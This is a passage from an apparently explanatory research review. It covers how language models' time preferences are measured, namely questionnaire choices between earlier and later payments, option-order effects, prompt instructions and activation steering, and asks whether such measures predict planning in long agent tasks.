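| 1 year | 55 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 years | 82 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 years | 92 | 53 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 years | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| None | 99 | 96 | 94 | 88 |

With deadlines of one to five years, only large commercial models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5.4, chose the six-month payment at least 95 percent of the time. Most open models about the size of Qwen3-4B or smaller chose it less than half the time.

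The figures near 50 percent for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 reflect the order of the options rather than indecision. With these deadlines, the model nearly always picked whichever option came first, so when the researchers swapped the two, it chose the same one at most 6 percent of the time. Order can also create the appearance of a time preference when there is no deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payment in 55 percent of those answers, which looks like mild patience, but it chose that payment 94 percent of the time when it came second and 17 percent when it came first. If someone tested a model before and after some change, with the options in a different order each time, they could mistake the effect of order for a new objective.

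Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models succeed by following a simple rule: choose the short-term option whenever the deadline is under ten years. The sudden change at ten years is weak evidence for this, because an agent that reasoned correctly about delivery dates would also switch exactly there. The smaller Claude models provide better evidence, because they went back to following the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years.

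We can roughly estimate γ from the answers without a deadline if we assume reward is proportional to money. The two payments are 9.5 years apart. An agent is indifferent between $20,000 at the earlier date and $100,000 at the later one if its yearly γ is 0.84. If the later payment is $300,000, it is indifferent at 0.75. GPT-5.4 chose the later payment 62.5 percent of the time at $100,000 and always at $300,000, so its yearly γ would be around 0.84 or slightly higher. The two Qwen models chose the later payment at least 94 percent of the time at every amount.

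Those Qwen answers don't agree with the questionnaire. With k = 0.0025 per day, $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700 today, and $100,000 in ten years is worth about $9,900, so a model with that discount function should take the $20,000. The disagreement would be larger if extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot. The questionnaire covers delays of days and months, so the comparison extrapolates the fitted curve a long way, but a discount rate is useful mainly if it predicts untested choices.

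The same study comes close to comparing one model before and after further training. Qwen3-4B can either reason at length or answer directly, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is a later version of the same size that only answers directly. With deadlines of one to five years, the original chose the right option 24 percent of the time and the later version 50 percent. The later version was following the order of the options, so its higher score did not reflect better planning. Both versions almost always chose the larger payment when there was no deadline, so the difference isn't a change in time preference either. The two versions may differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible. To attribute a change to fine-tuning, someone would have to ask one model the same questions, with the options in both orders, immediately before and after a single round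 of training.

### Whether longer waits need larger rewards

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked a more basic question, whether models require more money for a longer wait. They offered sums of up to about $85, with delays of up to 180 days, and fitted the probability of choosing the later payment as

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d × delay + b_r × premium)

The premium is how much larger the later payment is, as a percentage of the earlier one, and σ turns any number into a probability. For any agent that discounts, b_d should be negative and b_r positive, so that a longer delay requires a larger premium. Someone with the control group's k of 0.013 would require 9 percent more to wait a week and 234 percent more to wait 180 days.

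Most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on, the fitted premium fell as the delay grew. No reward function for money can explain that, because if the two sums stay the same and the later one becomes more attractive as the delay grows, its weight must be rising with delay. Either the model valued money more because it came later, which seems unlikely, or it was not trading money against time at all.

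Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. It required larger premiums for longer delays whether or not it reasoned first, but the premiums differed between the two modes. Both modes use the same network, so even for this model it is unclear which set of answers would count as its time preference.

Some questions compared a payment today with one in 14 days, and others compared a payment in 14 days with one in 28. The fitted formula includes only the gap between the dates, so it doesn't distinguish between these questions. The results therefore can't show whether a model discounts hyperbolically, which would require comparing the same gap at different distances from today.

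### What an instruction can change

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested how easily a prompt changes a model's choices. They gave 12 models a list of eight choices between small payments, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked each model for the first one where it would choose the later payment. From each answer they calculated a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. They then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented and compared the two averages.

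Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both of which reason before answering, came close to the largest possible difference of 0.33. Some models shifted in the wrong direction, including GPT-4o, which discounted more heavily when told to think of the future. Grok-3 and Gemma gave identical answers in every trial, while the smaller Llama model's answers to the same question varied widely. No model responded to being told it was a person in Iran, Europe or the United States.

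For the two models that responded, a sentence in the prompt produced nearly the largest change the test could measure, without any change to the network. This shows that the models follow instructions well, but it also suggests that such tests measure the role a model is playing. If a company added "be future-oriented" to its standard instructions, the measured γ might jump even though the model itself had not changed.

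The list also can't distinguish between discount factors above 0.95, the factor that matches the choice between 19 and 20 cents. Over four weeks, that corresponds to a yearly factor of about 0.51, so an agent that values next year's money at 60 percent of today's would get the same top score as one that values it at 99 percent. Because the list asks for a single switching point, it also can't detect whether a model would switch back and forth.

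### Changing the choice from inside the model

Researchers can also change the numbers that a network computes while it processes a prompt. In contrastive activation addition, they find a direction in those numbers that separates two kinds of text, here short-term and long-term choices, and add a multiple of it while the model runs. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used this method on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to 77 percent. Steering in the opposite direction made the model's free-form advice focus on immediate problems. At slightly higher strengths, the quality of its text fell.

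The researchers describe this as suggestive evidence. Layers 19 to 22 were the best for changing the network's answer, but the choice was easiest to read at layer 26, where a simple classifier was right 99.2 percent of the time. A preference may therefore not take effect in the same place where researchers can read it. The same region of the network also contains information about how reliable a chain of reasoning has been, so it isn't specific to time.

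Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used the method on the larger Qwen3-32B. They found the direction from one set of choices and tested it on different questions about money, with varying amounts and delays. Steering along it could strongly shift, either way, the point at which the model was indifferent between a smaller early payment and a larger late one. This is better evidence than a shift on the original questions would be, because the direction carried over to a new kind of choice.

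A shift in the indifference point still doesn't show that the model's discounting has changed. The added numbers might instead make large sums more attractive, or make the model favour any option that sounds responsible. These explanations predict different patterns. If γ rises to γ', the payment needed for a wait of d steps is multiplied by (γ/γ')ᵈ, so the effect should vanish when both payments arrive on the same day and grow with the delay between them. A stronger preference for large sums should have the same effect at every delay. A tendency to choose responsible-sounding options might depend on the wording and hardly on the dates.

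### From answers about money to conduct in long tasks

The questionnaire studies give little reason to think a model that says it would wait for $100,000 also works carefully early in a long task so that later steps go better. The models don't receive the money, and it is often unclear whether an answer describes what the model would choose, what a sensible person should choose or what the user wants to hear. The same model's answers also change with the order of the options and how the researchers ask. Long tasks also differ from the questionnaires because no one lists the options or states when their rewards will arrive.

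Mráz and Shenk provide one link between the two, finding that moderate steering also improved Qwen3-32B's performance on a planning-related measure from TravelPlanner, a test in which models plan trips. But drawing up a better itinerary is mainly a matter of skill, and a planner's patience doesn't determine that skill.

A more direct test would vary only the delay within a task. For example, a programming agent could spend 10 steps building a tool that later saves it 30 steps, with a known score for each finished piece of work. Researchers could then vary how long the agent has to wait for those savings. An agent that builds the tool when the savings come within 20 steps, but not when they come after 200, acts as though it discounts later rewards. It may also doubt that it will get that far, or lose track of the tool in the meantime, so researchers would have to check whether it can use a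 tool it built long before.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability over long tasks with its "time horizon". A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This ability is different from a planning horizon, which is how far ahead an agent cares about rewards. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use "time horizon" in another sense, for the deadline by which an outcome has to count.

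A long time horizon in METR's sense doesn't imply a long planning horizon. A model trained with MONA optimises one step at a time, but if an overseer approves each useful step, it could complete a task that takes a person all day. An agent with γ = 1 might give weight to rewards a million steps away and still be unable to finish ten steps without a mistake. The units differ too, since METR measures tasks in hours of human work, and a model may need only minutes for the same task.

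Capability and apparent patience can still rise together. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of making an irreparable mistake at each step. Its chance of completing a task falls to one half at 69 steps. If it accounts for this risk and maximizes expected total reward, it will turn down long projects just as an error-free agent with γ = 0.99 would. Reducing its error rate to 0.1 percent moves the halfway point to 693 steps, so the agent will accept some projects it used to refuse. It would seem more capable and more patient to an observer, although neither the rewards it wants nor how much it cares about their timing has changed.
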